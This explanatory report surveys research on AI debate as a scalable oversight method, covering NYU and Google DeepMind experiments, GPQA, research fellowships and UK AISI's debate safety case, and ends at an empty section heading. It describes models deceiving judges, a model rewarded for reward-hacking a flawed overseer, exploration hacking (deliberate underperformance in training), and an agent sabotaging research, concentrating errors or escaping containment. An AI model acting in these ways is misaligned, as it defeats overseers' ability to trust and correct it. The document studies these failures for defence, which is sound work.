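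More skilled debaters are also better at defending wrong answers, though, and Michael and colleagues could not rule out that the dishonest side had strong strategies that their students never found. They saw no serious trouble from obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a flaw that nobody can locate and which had worried OpenAI's researchers in 2020. This is not very surprising, because the evidence was a short story and the honest debater could look up any disputed passage.

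Judges' 84% accuracy with debate was also lower than the roughly 92% they would have scored by believing an honest reader of the story. The study therefore shows that debate helps when the judge cannot know which expert to trust. It did not test open consultancy, in which the expert chooses a side, so it leaves open how debate compares with consulting an expert who usually means well.

### Why the 2022 trials found nothing

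The two earlier NYU trials used the same questions and found no benefit from written arguments. Michael and colleagues gave three reasons for the different result. Their debates had no fixed end, so a debater who lied could always face another reply. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also couldn't open the story and had to rely on the debaters, while the 2022 judges could skim it and pay little attention to the arguments.

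The pilot sessions support the second reason. When the debaters argued without the judge, the honest debater tended to overestimate how convincing he had been and agree to stop too early, and judges still had basic confusions that a question would have cleared up. Mistakes by judges who stopped after one round give some support to the first reason.

The two sets of trials also measured different things, so both results can be true. In 2022 the control group had the story and the quotations but no arguments, so the trials measured what arguments add to evidence. In 2023 the control group had a single expert who lied half the time, so the study measured what a second expert adds to an unreliable one. Nobody in the 2023 study judged from the debaters' quotations alone, so the quotations may have accounted for most of the judges' accuracy, as they did in 2022.

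### GPQA, a test for experts

QuALITY had always been a stopgap, partly because its stories are on the web, so judges have to work without the internet. The group wanted questions for which a careful judge would still need the debaters, even with a search engine and hours to spare. Rein's test, GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), was meant to supply them.

People with PhD-level training in a branch of biology, physics or chemistry wrote the questions, each with four possible answers. A second specialist in the same branch answered and criticised each question, the writer revised it, and a third specialist answered the revised version. Skilled people from other fields then tried to answer it, with unlimited use of the web.

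As Bowman said in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the most successful questions required both difficult concepts and practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down. One chemistry question is about how many distinct isomers make up a reaction's product, with the clue that an intermediate compound is bright yellow. Papers about such compounds often don't mention their colour.

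Rein and his co-authors reported that specialists answered 65% of the 448 questions correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they later recognised. The outsiders spent more than half an hour per question on average and answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 with a search engine scored 39%. Oversight experiments need such a gap between specialists and outsiders, but Bowman thought the models of 2023 were not yet good enough to debate the questions.

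In the first experiments after models became good enough, Google DeepMind had a weaker model judge debates on GPQA and other tests that had no hidden text. Michael acknowledged in his 2024 talk that Google DeepMind had found no benefit on these tests.

Models have kept improving since then. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the model scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions that both specialists had answered correctly and most outsiders had got wrong. The gap between a lay judge and the best model is now wider than ever, and researchers can still assign one copy of a model to defend a wrong answer and see whether the judge notices. The judge would have to work without a chatbot, because "unlimited use of the web" now includes systems that can answer the questions.

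GPQA now leaves little room for oversight to improve on the model's own answers. A judge who accepts everything Astra tells her scores 96%, so any oversight method could add at most four points, or about eight questions, and the official answers to some of those may be wrong. Sandwiching also requires a group of experts who are clearly better than the model and can settle which answers are right, and no such group exists here. The questions have been public since 2023, so a model may have been trained on some of them, in which case its score overstates what it could work out for itself. GPQA remains useful for experiments with older or smaller models as the experts, but for overseeing the strongest current models it has much the same defect that QuALITY had in 2023.

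### Training a model to win debates

The group's next study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), trained a model to debate by playing against itself, as proposed in 2018. Anthropic had previously trained debaters from its model Claude 2, using a version of debate in which each side wrote one long argument. The accuracy of a model judge rose from 73% to 78% during that training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael did not consider this increase significant and noted that Anthropic had no baseline for comparison. They aimed to show a significant increase over a baseline, using a model anyone could download and public code. Funding again came from the Schmidts, Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation, along with credits from OpenAI.

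The debates again used QuALITY, and the judge could not see the story. Each debater gave two speeches, the second after reading the opponent's first, and the judge asked no questions.

The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which needed training of its own. Untrained, it agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time, and the probabilities it gave were unreliable. According to *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024), an interim report that Arnesen posted under his username, the judge's error rate rose by ten percentage points if the dishonest debater opened and closed a speech by announcing that its answer was correct. This tactic stopped working after the researchers trained the judge on 1,611 transcripts to predict what human judges had decided and how sure they had been.

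The debater was a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, modified to take in a whole story. It first learned to imitate about 2,600 speeches. Some were by the NYU students, and most were by GPT-4 Turbo, from a study led by Akbir Khan. After that it practised against itself, in a process that went as follows:

1. Two copies of the model debate a question. The researchers pick one copy as the target of the training.
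2. The target writes two alternative opening speeches, and the debate splits into two branches. In each branch it writes two alternative second speeches, so there are now four complete debates.
3. The judge reads all four and gives its confidence in the target's answer. A second speech scores the judge's confidence in the one debate where it appears. An opening speech scores the average of its two.
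4. This produces three pairs of speeches, in which both members of a pair defend the same answer at the same point in a debate. The model trains to favour the higher-scoring speech in each pair.

The last step uses a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of outputs. In ordinary DPO one member of the pair is simply the winner. Arnesen and colleagues kept the size of the difference. If the judge's confidence was *C*₁ after one speech and *C*₂ after the other, the model's target was to prefer the first with probability

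P = σ(7 × (*C*₁ − *C*₂)),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. For confidences of 80% and 60%, P is σ(1.4), or about 0.80. For 61% and 60% it is about 0.52, so a trivial difference hardly affects the training.

The model's own preference comes from how far it has moved from its starting point. Let *r*₁ be the probability that the model now gives to the first speech, divided by the probability it gave before this training, and *r*₂ the same ratio for the second speech. The model's preference is

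Q = σ(0.5 × (log *r*₁ − log *r*₂)),

and training brings Q towards P. In the example, Q equals 0.80 when *r*₁ is about sixteen times *r*₂. The model then has no reason to go further, which helps to keep it from drifting into gibberish that happens to please the judge. A small additional term raises the probability of the better speech directly.

The researchers did this twice, each time adding 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. The training never used the correct answers to those questions, and it rewarded a speech for a false answer as much as a speech for a true one if both convinced the judge equally well.

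After training, the model won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated speeches. The judge received no training on these debates, but on 433 new questions it was right four percentage points more often when it read debates between two copies of the fully trained model than between two copies of the starting version. The gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶).

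### What the judge gained from

Arnesen and colleagues also used the same method to train consultants, which try to persuade the judge with nobody arguing against them. They presented the consultants' speeches in three ways. In single consultancy, the judge reads one consultant's speeches. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average its two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants together, as in a debate, but neither consultant has seen what the other wrote. The figures below are averages over all stages of training. The right-hand column covers only the questions, a third of the total, on which the starting debater chose the wrong side when allowed to choose.

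| | All questions | Questions the debater itself got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 65.7% |

Debate improved the judge's accuracy by nine points over single consultancy, the baseline in the 2023 study. Most of that gain came from hearing both sides, since debate was only two points better than two consultants who ignored each other. The judge was also as accurate after debates with one speech a side, which allowed no replies, as after debates with two. The rebuttals therefore seem to have helped the judge little or not at all, although the 2018 case for debate rests on lies being easy to refute. If so, debate training succeeded, but the experiment did little to test the reason people expected debate to work.

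Training against an opponent changed how the models argued. The fully trained debater quoted almost twice as much from the story as the starting version did. The consultant quoted less as training went on, and 98% of the quotations in its final version's second speech were repeats from the first. The debater's improvement also carried over to another judge, an untrained GPT-4o, much better than the consultant's did. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that the consultant had learned to exploit one judge's quirks. Longer training made debaters more useful to the judge but had no detectable effect on consultants' usefulness in any of the three formats.

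The right-hand column allows a rough comparison with open consultancy. The starting debater picked the right side 66% of the time, so a judge who always accepted its choice would have scored 66%, well below the 77% for debate. That judge would have scored zero on the questions the debater got wrong, while debate led to the right answer on about two-thirds of them, which is the pattern one hopes for from an oversight method. However, the comparison favors debate because nobody had trained the model to answer questions, and a small model's own answer is an easy baseline to beat.

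The judge, GPT-4, was also a far more capable model than the debaters. Its only disadvantage was that it couldn't see the story, and even this may not have been a disadvantage, since the stories are on the web and GPT-4 had probably read them in training. The group had tried weaker judges, but GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and another open model judged debates barely better than chance. In July 2024, samarnesen wrote that the group had "yet to observe any evidence" that a weaker model could use debate to oversee a stronger one. He suspected that the small models were just bad at following a long transcript, in which case better small models would solve the problem.

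Arnesen and colleagues warned that more capable debaters might still find arguments that confuse the judge, and that the result might not hold outside reading comprehension. Michael said in his talk that nobody had yet shown that debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

### The group after 2024

Bowman now works full time on AI safety at Anthropic and is on long-term leave from NYU. According to his mentor profile at MATS, a research fellowship, his group studies alignment and AI welfare, with a focus on evaluation. The profile does not list debate among his interests. Rein moved to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, founded by Beth Barnes after she left OpenAI. Michael went to Scale AI, a data-labelling company, to run its safety research.

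The Alignment Research Group still exists. In July, NYU (2026) announced that the group, led by Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren, had joined a network of universities that Microsoft supports for research on AI safety and security. Membership came with an unrestricted gift of $25,000. The announcement describes the group's subject as the long-term effects of deploying highly capable AI and does not mention debate.

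## Research fellowships and the debate studies they produced

NYU's model learned to debate partly from speeches that GPT-4 Turbo had written for an earlier study led by Akbir Khan, a doctoral student at University College London (UCL). John Hughes and Dan Valentine, who ran most of that study's experiments, joined it through MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a nonprofit fellowship that places people who want to work on AI safety with established researchers for about three months.

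### From a mentor's question to a paper

MATS accepts applicants without experience in AI safety, but it tests them heavily. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS first asked for two references and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants who want to run experiments then take a coding assessment of three to five hours. Applicants who pass this stage rank the "streams" they want to join, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors interview and rank the candidates, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to match candidates with streams.

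Each fellow in that cohort will receive $19,200 for twelve weeks, along with housing, meals and travel. On its website, MATS also promises $24,000 for computing, and in its announcement it raises that to as much as $16,000 a month for technical projects. The summer 2026 cohort was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS has since moved to three cohorts a year, and its first autumn cohort began on 28 September. The mentors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and the nonprofit Redwood Research.

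Mentors differ in how much say they give fellows over the topic. In one cybersecurity stream the mentors assign it, while in others mentors and fellows settle it in conversation over the first couple of weeks. The stream that lists scalable oversight among its subjects has a large pool of mentors, and Anthropic opens it with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows try some out for about a week and then state their preferences. They can also pitch their own ideas, but the researcher who pitched a project normally becomes its main mentor and leads its important decisions.

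Twelve weeks is rarely enough for a study with human subjects. In Khan's study, the human trials lasted eleven weeks, not counting the work on the models. Fellows can therefore apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who applied.

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) requires a smaller commitment. It is remote and part-time, and lasts three months. Mentees can work 5 to 20 hours a week, and mentors give 2 to 10. Kairos, which runs the programme, counted 309 mentees on 80 projects in autumn 2025. By spring 2026 SPAR listed 137 projects. It looks for mentors with about the experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow, so people who have completed MATS can mentor in SPAR.

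Only two of the 137 projects were labelled "scalable oversight", and neither involved debate. Rishub Jain of Google DeepMind led one, on combining people and AI to spot harmful conversations. According to its page on the funding site Manifund, the team planned to collect cases on which people and AI systems each scored below 70%, then try ways of dividing the work between them, such as giving each the sub-tasks it does better. Pascal Berrang and Luca Arnaboldi of the University of Birmingham led the other, an attempt to prove mathematically that the filters placed around a model have certain safety properties.

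### Making debaters more persuasive

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied how a judge's accuracy changes as debaters get better at winning. Four of the ten authors were at UCL and four at Anthropic, including Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez. Hughes also worked at Speechmatics, a speech-recognition company. A British research council, UCL, MATS, the Effective Ventures Fund, Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR AI helped fund the work, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave access to their models.

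The researchers again used the hard QuALITY questions, offering the right answer and the best decoy for each, and hid the story from the judge. The debaters were language models. Each wrote up to 150 words a round for three rounds, and a lone consultant could write up to 300 a round, so the judge never read more than 900 words. Software marked every quotation that matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only marked quotations.

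Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive mainly by sampling, without training them. A model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and another model, which had not seen the story, picked the version most likely to convince the judge. They also tried rewriting arguments in response to a model's criticism, which helped less. Neither method required anyone to know the right answer.

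To measure persuasiveness, they held a tournament among 20 debaters, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. A debater rated *E*₁ beats one rated *E*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

The ratings use Claude 2.1, writing one version of each argument, as the zero point. GPT-4 Turbo, using the best of sixteen versions, has a rating of 141, which means it should win about 69% of debates against Claude.

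Debaters won more often when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. Khan and colleagues then had copies of the same model debate each other on new questions. The higher a debater's rating, the more often the judge reached the right answer. In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

The main comparison used the strongest debater and 47 questions. The researchers selected the 21 human judges from 30 recruits, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions.

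| | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help (naive baseline) | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge reads the story | 92.5% | about 89%, from earlier tests |

The 60% for unaided people comes from a separate set of 24 questions, because nobody could judge the same question twice. People judged debates just as accurately whether or not they could question the debaters. NYU had found no advantage for debate over consultancy when GPT-4 was the expert, so the ten-point gap here is an improvement on earlier results with model debaters.

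Judges were also somewhat underconfident after debates, unlike the NYU judges. Excluding judgments made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on those 94% of the time. This is closer to Bowman's hope for judges who can be trusted when they are sure. However, the form capped confidence at 95%, which ruled out the near-certain mistakes that hurt the NYU judges most.

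### Why persuasion favoured the truth

In a debate over a story, the text usually contains better evidence for the honest side, whose main problem is finding it. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a person had judged wrongly, and in 67% of them the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Picking the best of sixteen attempts partly fixes this, but it helps the dishonest debater less because the story may contain no better passage.

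The same help made dishonest consultants harder to catch, as the NYU researchers had predicted. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence from the consultant. Khan and colleagues also suggest that RLHF had left the models better at defending true answers than false ones, so consultants had more room to improve when arguing for false answers. But the debaters had the same training, and the honest side's advantage grew among them, so the difference seems to come from having an opponent.

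It is less clear that the opponent's arguments matter. GPT-4 Turbo judged more accurately when it saw only the two sides' quotations than when it also saw their arguments, and it did worst with arguments alone. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, so later rebuttals did not help them. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. These findings agree with NYU's 2022 trials, where quotations helped and arguments did not. Persuasive debaters may have helped the judge mainly by finding better evidence, and the results give little support to the claim that lies are easy to refute.

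Persuasiveness and accuracy may also be linked simply because better models are better at both reading and persuading. The strongest predictor of a debater's rating was which model it was. When people judged debates between two weaker models, their accuracy fell, as the ratings predicted. But it was about the same for both models, even though one was rated 79 and the other −60, so the ratings, which reflect what persuades GPT-4 Turbo, are only a rough guide to what persuades people.

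Khan and colleagues say the result depends on quotations the judge can trust. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. GPT-4 Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it had the story, so a judge who simply accepted its answers would have done better than either kind of judge did with debate.

### Google DeepMind's wider test

A few months later, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helped when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. All eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, and they reused the set-up and prompts from Khan's study where they could. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine test sets. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five others covered mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and exam-style knowledge, and nobody had extra material for them. The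 ninth contained questions about images that everyone could see.

Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and four models each served as judge. Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. Kenton and colleagues regarded direct answering, in which the judge answers the question with no help, as a harder comparison. The table shows how debate compared with direct answering on the text questions.

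| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Gemma, the weakest judge, was probably too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it was as capable as the debaters. The two judges in between come closest to the situation scalable oversight is meant for, and they gained little or nothing from debate. There was also no significant difference on the questions with images.

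Debate looks good when the article is hidden from the judge because the debaters give her facts she doesn't have. Even then, every judge did better by reading the article herself than by watching a debate about it. When nothing is hidden, the debaters can offer only better reasoning, and the judge has to recognise it as better. This second setup is closer to overseeing a superhuman system, so the right-hand column deserves more weight than the left.

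Persuasiveness also mattered less here. Choosing the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating but did not make the judge significantly more accurate. Stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate on tasks with a hidden article, but there was no clear trend on other tasks. Kenton and colleagues concluded that Khan's finding might not carry over well to tasks other than QuALITY.

Their most encouraging result came from a version they called open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model believes and its opponent must defend the other. When the model's belief was wrong, judges were much more likely to notice than in open consultancy, where nobody argues back. But judges also rejected more of the model's correct answers. On the hidden-article questions this outweighed the benefit, and open consultancy had higher overall accuracy. On the other questions the two were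 about equally accurate. A developer using the verdicts as a training signal might still prefer open debate, since it is less likely to reinforce the model's existing mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic, partly because language models are trained far more on answering questions than on judging debates, so training a judge might help. They had trained neither the judges nor the debaters, so their experiment, like most others, tested the 2018 proposal only indirectly.

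### Rewarding a model for fooling its overseer

The debaters in both studies had been trained with RLHF, which discourages lying. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (Yoav, Juan V and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded a model for deceiving. The project began at MATS with Julian Michael, one of the leaders of NYU's 2023 debate study, as mentor. EA Funds, a charitable grantmaker, supported it.

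Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. An oversight method may look safe in an experiment only because the model never found a way to cheat. Yoav and colleagues therefore used two overseers, a flawed one that set the reward and a flawless one for reference. The model earned a bonus when the flawed overseer rated its work higher than the flawless one did, and no bonus when the two agreed.

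The task was a simplified version of the party game Codenames. The model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it hits a bad one. The score is the number of good words it guesses before the bad one. Suppose *wave* and *ship* are good and *whale* is bad. Someone who overlooks *whale* may think "ocean" is a good clue, but it scores zero if the program guesses *whale* first.

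The overseers were also short programs, each with a deliberate flaw. A negligent overseer ignored two of the bad words. A biased one checked all four but treated two of them as half as similar to the clue as they really were. Yoav and colleagues trained Llama 2, a small open model, under three methods:

- In the basic method, the overseer estimates the score by itself.
- In "consultancy", the model also lists the good words it is aiming at, and the overseer checks whether the guesser will pick them all. Since the model chooses what to defend, this is closer to open consultancy.
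- In the critiques method, a second model names bad words that it claims the guesser will pick before a target, and the overseer checks only those claims. This resembles a debate with one turn.

The table gives the true scores after training, with and without the incentive to cheat.

| | Negligent overseer | Negligent, with incentive | Biased overseer | Biased, with incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
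| Basic | 2.78 | 1.73 | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Consultancy | 2.70 | 2.35 | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| Critiques | 2.95 | 2.87 | 2.60 | 2.40 |

The basic method scored 3.29 with a flawless overseer and 2.78 with a negligent one, a loss that might seem acceptable. Adding the incentive lowered the true score to 1.73, but the overseer's own estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00. Anyone watching only that estimate would have missed the drop, and testing the method without the incentive would not have revealed that it was possible.

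The critiques method still worked when the overseer was negligent because the overseer no longer had to go through the bad words, a result that Yoav and colleagues acknowledge their code guaranteed. The results for bias are more informative, since none of the methods corrects it. Cheating still did less damage under consultancy and critiques than under the basic method. Critiques also needed about two word comparisons per clue, against nine for the basic method, though training took more computing.

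The game leaves out one of debate's worst problems. A reader commented that the most damaging critique available is always the bad word that really would end the round, so a critic cannot mislead the overseer with a compelling but false objection, and obfuscated arguments could not arise. The useful contribution is the test, which other researchers could apply to a proper debate with a human or model judge.

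### Who chose the questions

Fellowships have brought people into the field. Hughes came from a speech-recognition company and ran the model experiments in one of the best-known debate papers. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, two of them MATS fellows, built a benchmark for comparing oversight methods. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and MATS had earlier announced that about a tenth of its alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups. But a programme this selective probably admits many people who were heading into the field anyway.

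There is also good evidence that the labs kept much of their influence over what newcomers worked on. Khan led the 2024 study, but its statement of contributions credits Perez, of Anthropic and FAR AI, with "a tremendous amount of experimental ideas". Anthropic was training its own debaters on QuALITY around the same time. It helped pay for a study that used more than a thousand hours of human judging, which few fellows could have afforded alone. The pitch sessions now make this arrangement routine. MATS says fellows in that stream often go on to work at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI.

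Khan's study also influenced later work at Google DeepMind, which built its larger experiment on Khan's design, and at NYU, which trained a debater on the speeches. UK AISI later cited the Khan and Google DeepMind papers as the earlier experimental work that new researchers should read. The Codenames project shows that fellowship research doesn't need a frontier lab's question or money. A charity funded the project, and its central idea came from a post by Redwood. But it used a small model in a word game and was published as a forum post.

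SPAR provides a rough check on what happens when the labs have less say. Most of its mentors in spring 2026 came from universities and nonprofits or worked independently, and they proposed projects ranging from interpretability to pandemic prevention. Two projects were labeled scalable oversight, and a Google DeepMind researcher proposed one of them. Fellowships have so far done more to increase the number of people who can run oversight experiments than the number who decide which ones to run.

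## The UK AI Security Institute's agenda and its debate safety case

UK AISI was better placed than most newcomers to choose its own questions, because it had government money and a research director who had helped invent debate. The British government founded the institute in November 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and much of its work is testing companies' models. The research director, Geoffrey Irving, was the first author of the 2018 debate proposal. He agreed to join in December 2023 and started in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving writes that he had previously led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind.

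Irving had expected to give up technical safety research and advise on policy instead. He thought most of the research he cared about needed an AI company's models and computing power. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he was leaving in 2026, he called this view "a bad take" and said there was far more room for independent research than he had realised.

The institute usually tests a defence by attacking it. If a company has trained a model to refuse to help with biological weapons, for example, testers can try to get round the refusals. That approach doesn't work for a model that is more capable than its overseers and might pursue aims of its own, because there is no established defence to attack. Soon after Irving arrived, the institute set up a team to work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The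 team later split into several, and the institute now has an alignment team, which studies how to stop AI systems from attempting harm.

### Finding the gaps in an argument

In the agenda it published in May 2025, UK AISI's alignment team proposed writing rough safety cases for systems that don't exist yet, using techniques that are only partly worked out. Engineers normally write safety cases for systems they have built. Where a claim in one of these rough cases has no evidence behind it, the team tries to restate the gap as a problem that researchers in an existing field could solve without first becoming experts in AI safety, and to fund them to do it. For example, complexity theorists could study whether a dishonest debater can always make an argument too long to refute, and cognitive scientists could study how people go wrong when judging arguments. The institute later set up a grants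 programme, the Alignment Project, for such work.

Dividing the work this way lets groups work in parallel. For example, one group can look for inputs that would make a model misbehave while another designs oversight methods on the assumption that the first will succeed. But a safety case needs all its essential claims, so solving most of the problems may be of little use if one proves impossible to solve.

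The team started with honesty. Many of the ways an AI system could do great harm involve deceiving people, and people could ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous. Honesty is also easier to define than good values. The team wanted what it called asymptotic guarantees, meaning proofs that a system will have some property if its training gets enough time, data and computing. It thought experiments on current models were probably too weak as evidence about much stronger ones, and that a complete formal proof about a neural network was probably out of reach.

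### An AI researcher in a sealed datacentre

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, applied the method to debate. All four authors worked at UK AISI. Marie Davidsen Buhl was also at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, and Jacob Pfau at NYU. Earlier safety case sketches argued that a model was too weak to do harm, or that safeguards would prevent it from doing harm. Theirs was the first detailed sketch to argue that a model able to do great harm would not try to do so.

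The debate safety case describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research. One copy, the oracle, discusses ideas with staff and cannot run code. Another copy, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send the agent a question, such as how a program that operates a computer should store what it has seen. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre.

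The agent could sabotage the research, for example by faking data or hiding a bug, so that the company trusts an unsafe method. Buhl and colleagues limit the questions to technical matters, where they expect people's judgments to be less biased than on questions of value. Their detailed argument covers only the risk that the agent produces false research. A full safety case would also have to show that the oracle could not manipulate staff and that the agent could not escape or send out malicious code.

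"Honest" here means giving correct answers, so an agent that makes an innocent mistake counts as dishonest. This is stricter than the ordinary meaning, but it avoids having to find out what a model believes. The argument then rests on four claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the company is using the agent.
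4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

### Learning to play well

Debaters are good at the game if they are close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by playing differently. Buhl and colleagues need to show that debaters this good can exist without impossible amounts of computing, and that training will find them. To show the first, they hoped to use a mathematical proof about prover-estimator debate, a new and then unpublished protocol in which one debater breaks an argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true.

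It is fairly easy to see that training has stopped improving the debaters, but much harder to tell whether they have reached the best play or got stuck. The evidence that training can reach the best play was weak. Efficient methods can solve a related kind of game when every option can be listed in a table, but debate is far too large for that. A model may also have learned something from thousands of examples that would take an enormous argument to set out step by step.

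The argument also assumes that the model does not engage in exploration hacking, which means deliberately underperforming in training, for example by avoiding a good move so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to rule this out and called it a major gap in the sketch. They thought it was the main way training could converge on the wrong solution, but said this was "mostly a hunch."

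### Why winning should mean telling the truth

Nobody can check all of the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that goes through every possible argument and counterargument, with a human judge at the end of every branch. The process would be far too large to run, but they assume that it would nearly always reach the truth. They then have to show that debate gives almost the same answers and that this assumption is correct.

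Obfuscated arguments are the main reason a debate might not match the full process. The full process would eventually reach the bad step in a long argument, while a debate that follows one path might miss it. Buhl and colleagues expected their new protocol to solve this problem, but only for questions whose answers are what they call stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities that go into an answer don't change the conclusion.

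Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 independent steps all being right. If each step is 99% likely, the conclusion is about 82% likely, but if each is 96% likely, it is only about 44% likely. A debater who misjudges every step by three percentage points therefore gets the wrong verdict. On an unstable question like this, the protocol would give no answer, which is safe but useless. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence about how many real research questions are stable.

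They also saw ways the imaginary process itself could go wrong. A debater could use a word in different senses in different branches of an argument. If "robust" means "passes our tests" in one branch and "cannot be fooled" in another, each judge may approve the branch she sees even though the whole argument is false. Cross-examination would catch the inconsistency, but the new protocol did not include cross-examination. Some true claims are also hard to argue for, such as an experienced researcher's sense that an experiment isn't worth running.

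The process also depends on its human judges. A company could not have a person judge the end of every branch, so in the sketch a model judges most of them by predicting what a person would decide. Random mistakes should even out during training, but people's consistent mistakes will not, and the model may add some of its own. Buhl and colleagues suggested measuring judges' accuracy in subjects like mathematics, where researchers can check the answers, although accuracy might differ in subjects where they can't. They expected good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

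Existing debate experiments, mostly on hidden stories, offered limited support for this claim because their short debates did not divide a question into many smaller ones.

### Staying honest in use

The agent might become less honest once the company starts using it, either because the work differs from its training or because it had only been behaving well for the trainers. The proposed remedy is to keep training it. Two debaters argue over every action the agent takes, on questions such as whether it was the right next step, and the company regularly updates the model using the same rewards as before. The company would have to supply most of the evidence that this works, by showing that the updates were frequent enough and reached every copy of the model.

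The finished paper gets a more thorough check. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and staff use the paper only if it passes every debate. If a false paper has a one-in-five chance of passing a single debate, and the debates are independent, it has about a one-in-3,000 chance of passing five. But the same model would debate each time before the same simulated judge, so the debates may not be independent. If a flaw missed in one debate is missed in all five, the false paper still has a one-in-five chance of getting through.

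### How many mistakes a company can afford

Continued training corrects mistakes after the agent has made them, so it makes sense only where the company can afford some mistakes. Buhl and colleagues take their definition of such a "low-stakes" setting from Paul Christiano. Let *ρ* be the most that any single decision can cost and *k* the delay before the next update, counted in decisions. The setting is low-stakes if *ρk*, roughly the most the model can cost between updates, is small compared with everything at stake. They suggest that, over *T* decisions, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system could be limited to something proportional to

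*ρk*√*T* + *ρε*′*T*,

where *ε*′ is the error rate that remains after debate training. The first term covers the cost of adjusting to new conditions. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average cost per decision falls towards zero. The second term covers errors that debate doesn't correct, and it keeps growing for as long as the agent works.

Whether the remaining errors matter depends on how many it takes to do serious harm. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run in the sealed datacentre, and one action in 1,000 is bad. If it takes ten bad actions to get a false paper through the checks, and bad actions occur at random, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. Now suppose the company gives the same agent access to its main servers, where a single bad action could send a copy of the model to an outsider. The chance of at least one bad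 action in 1,000 is 63%, so an error rate that is easily low enough for the sealed datacentre would be far too high on the main servers.

Even in the datacentre, the calculation depends on the errors being spread out. An average of one bad action per run could also mean ten in every tenth run and none in the others, and a model sabotaging research would have reason to concentrate them in this way. UK AISI's team acknowledges in its agenda that the worst case is a model that can choose when to fail. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as possible, and rely on resetting the datacentre to stop errors from adding up across runs. But they work from the expected number of errors per run, which doesn't limit how many can occur in a particular run, and the argument needs such a limit too.

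Buhl and colleagues also had not measured how many bad actions sabotage would take. The number could fall as the agent improved, and an agent might mislead the company gradually over many papers, each with nothing clearly false in it. They expected the most dangerous superhuman systems to need a different argument, because a few errors could be disastrous. One idea was to debate several possible actions before the agent took any of them, but they thought this would solve only part of the problem. The sketch would apply most directly to early, carefully contained systems that help with alignment research.

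### Mistakes that judges share

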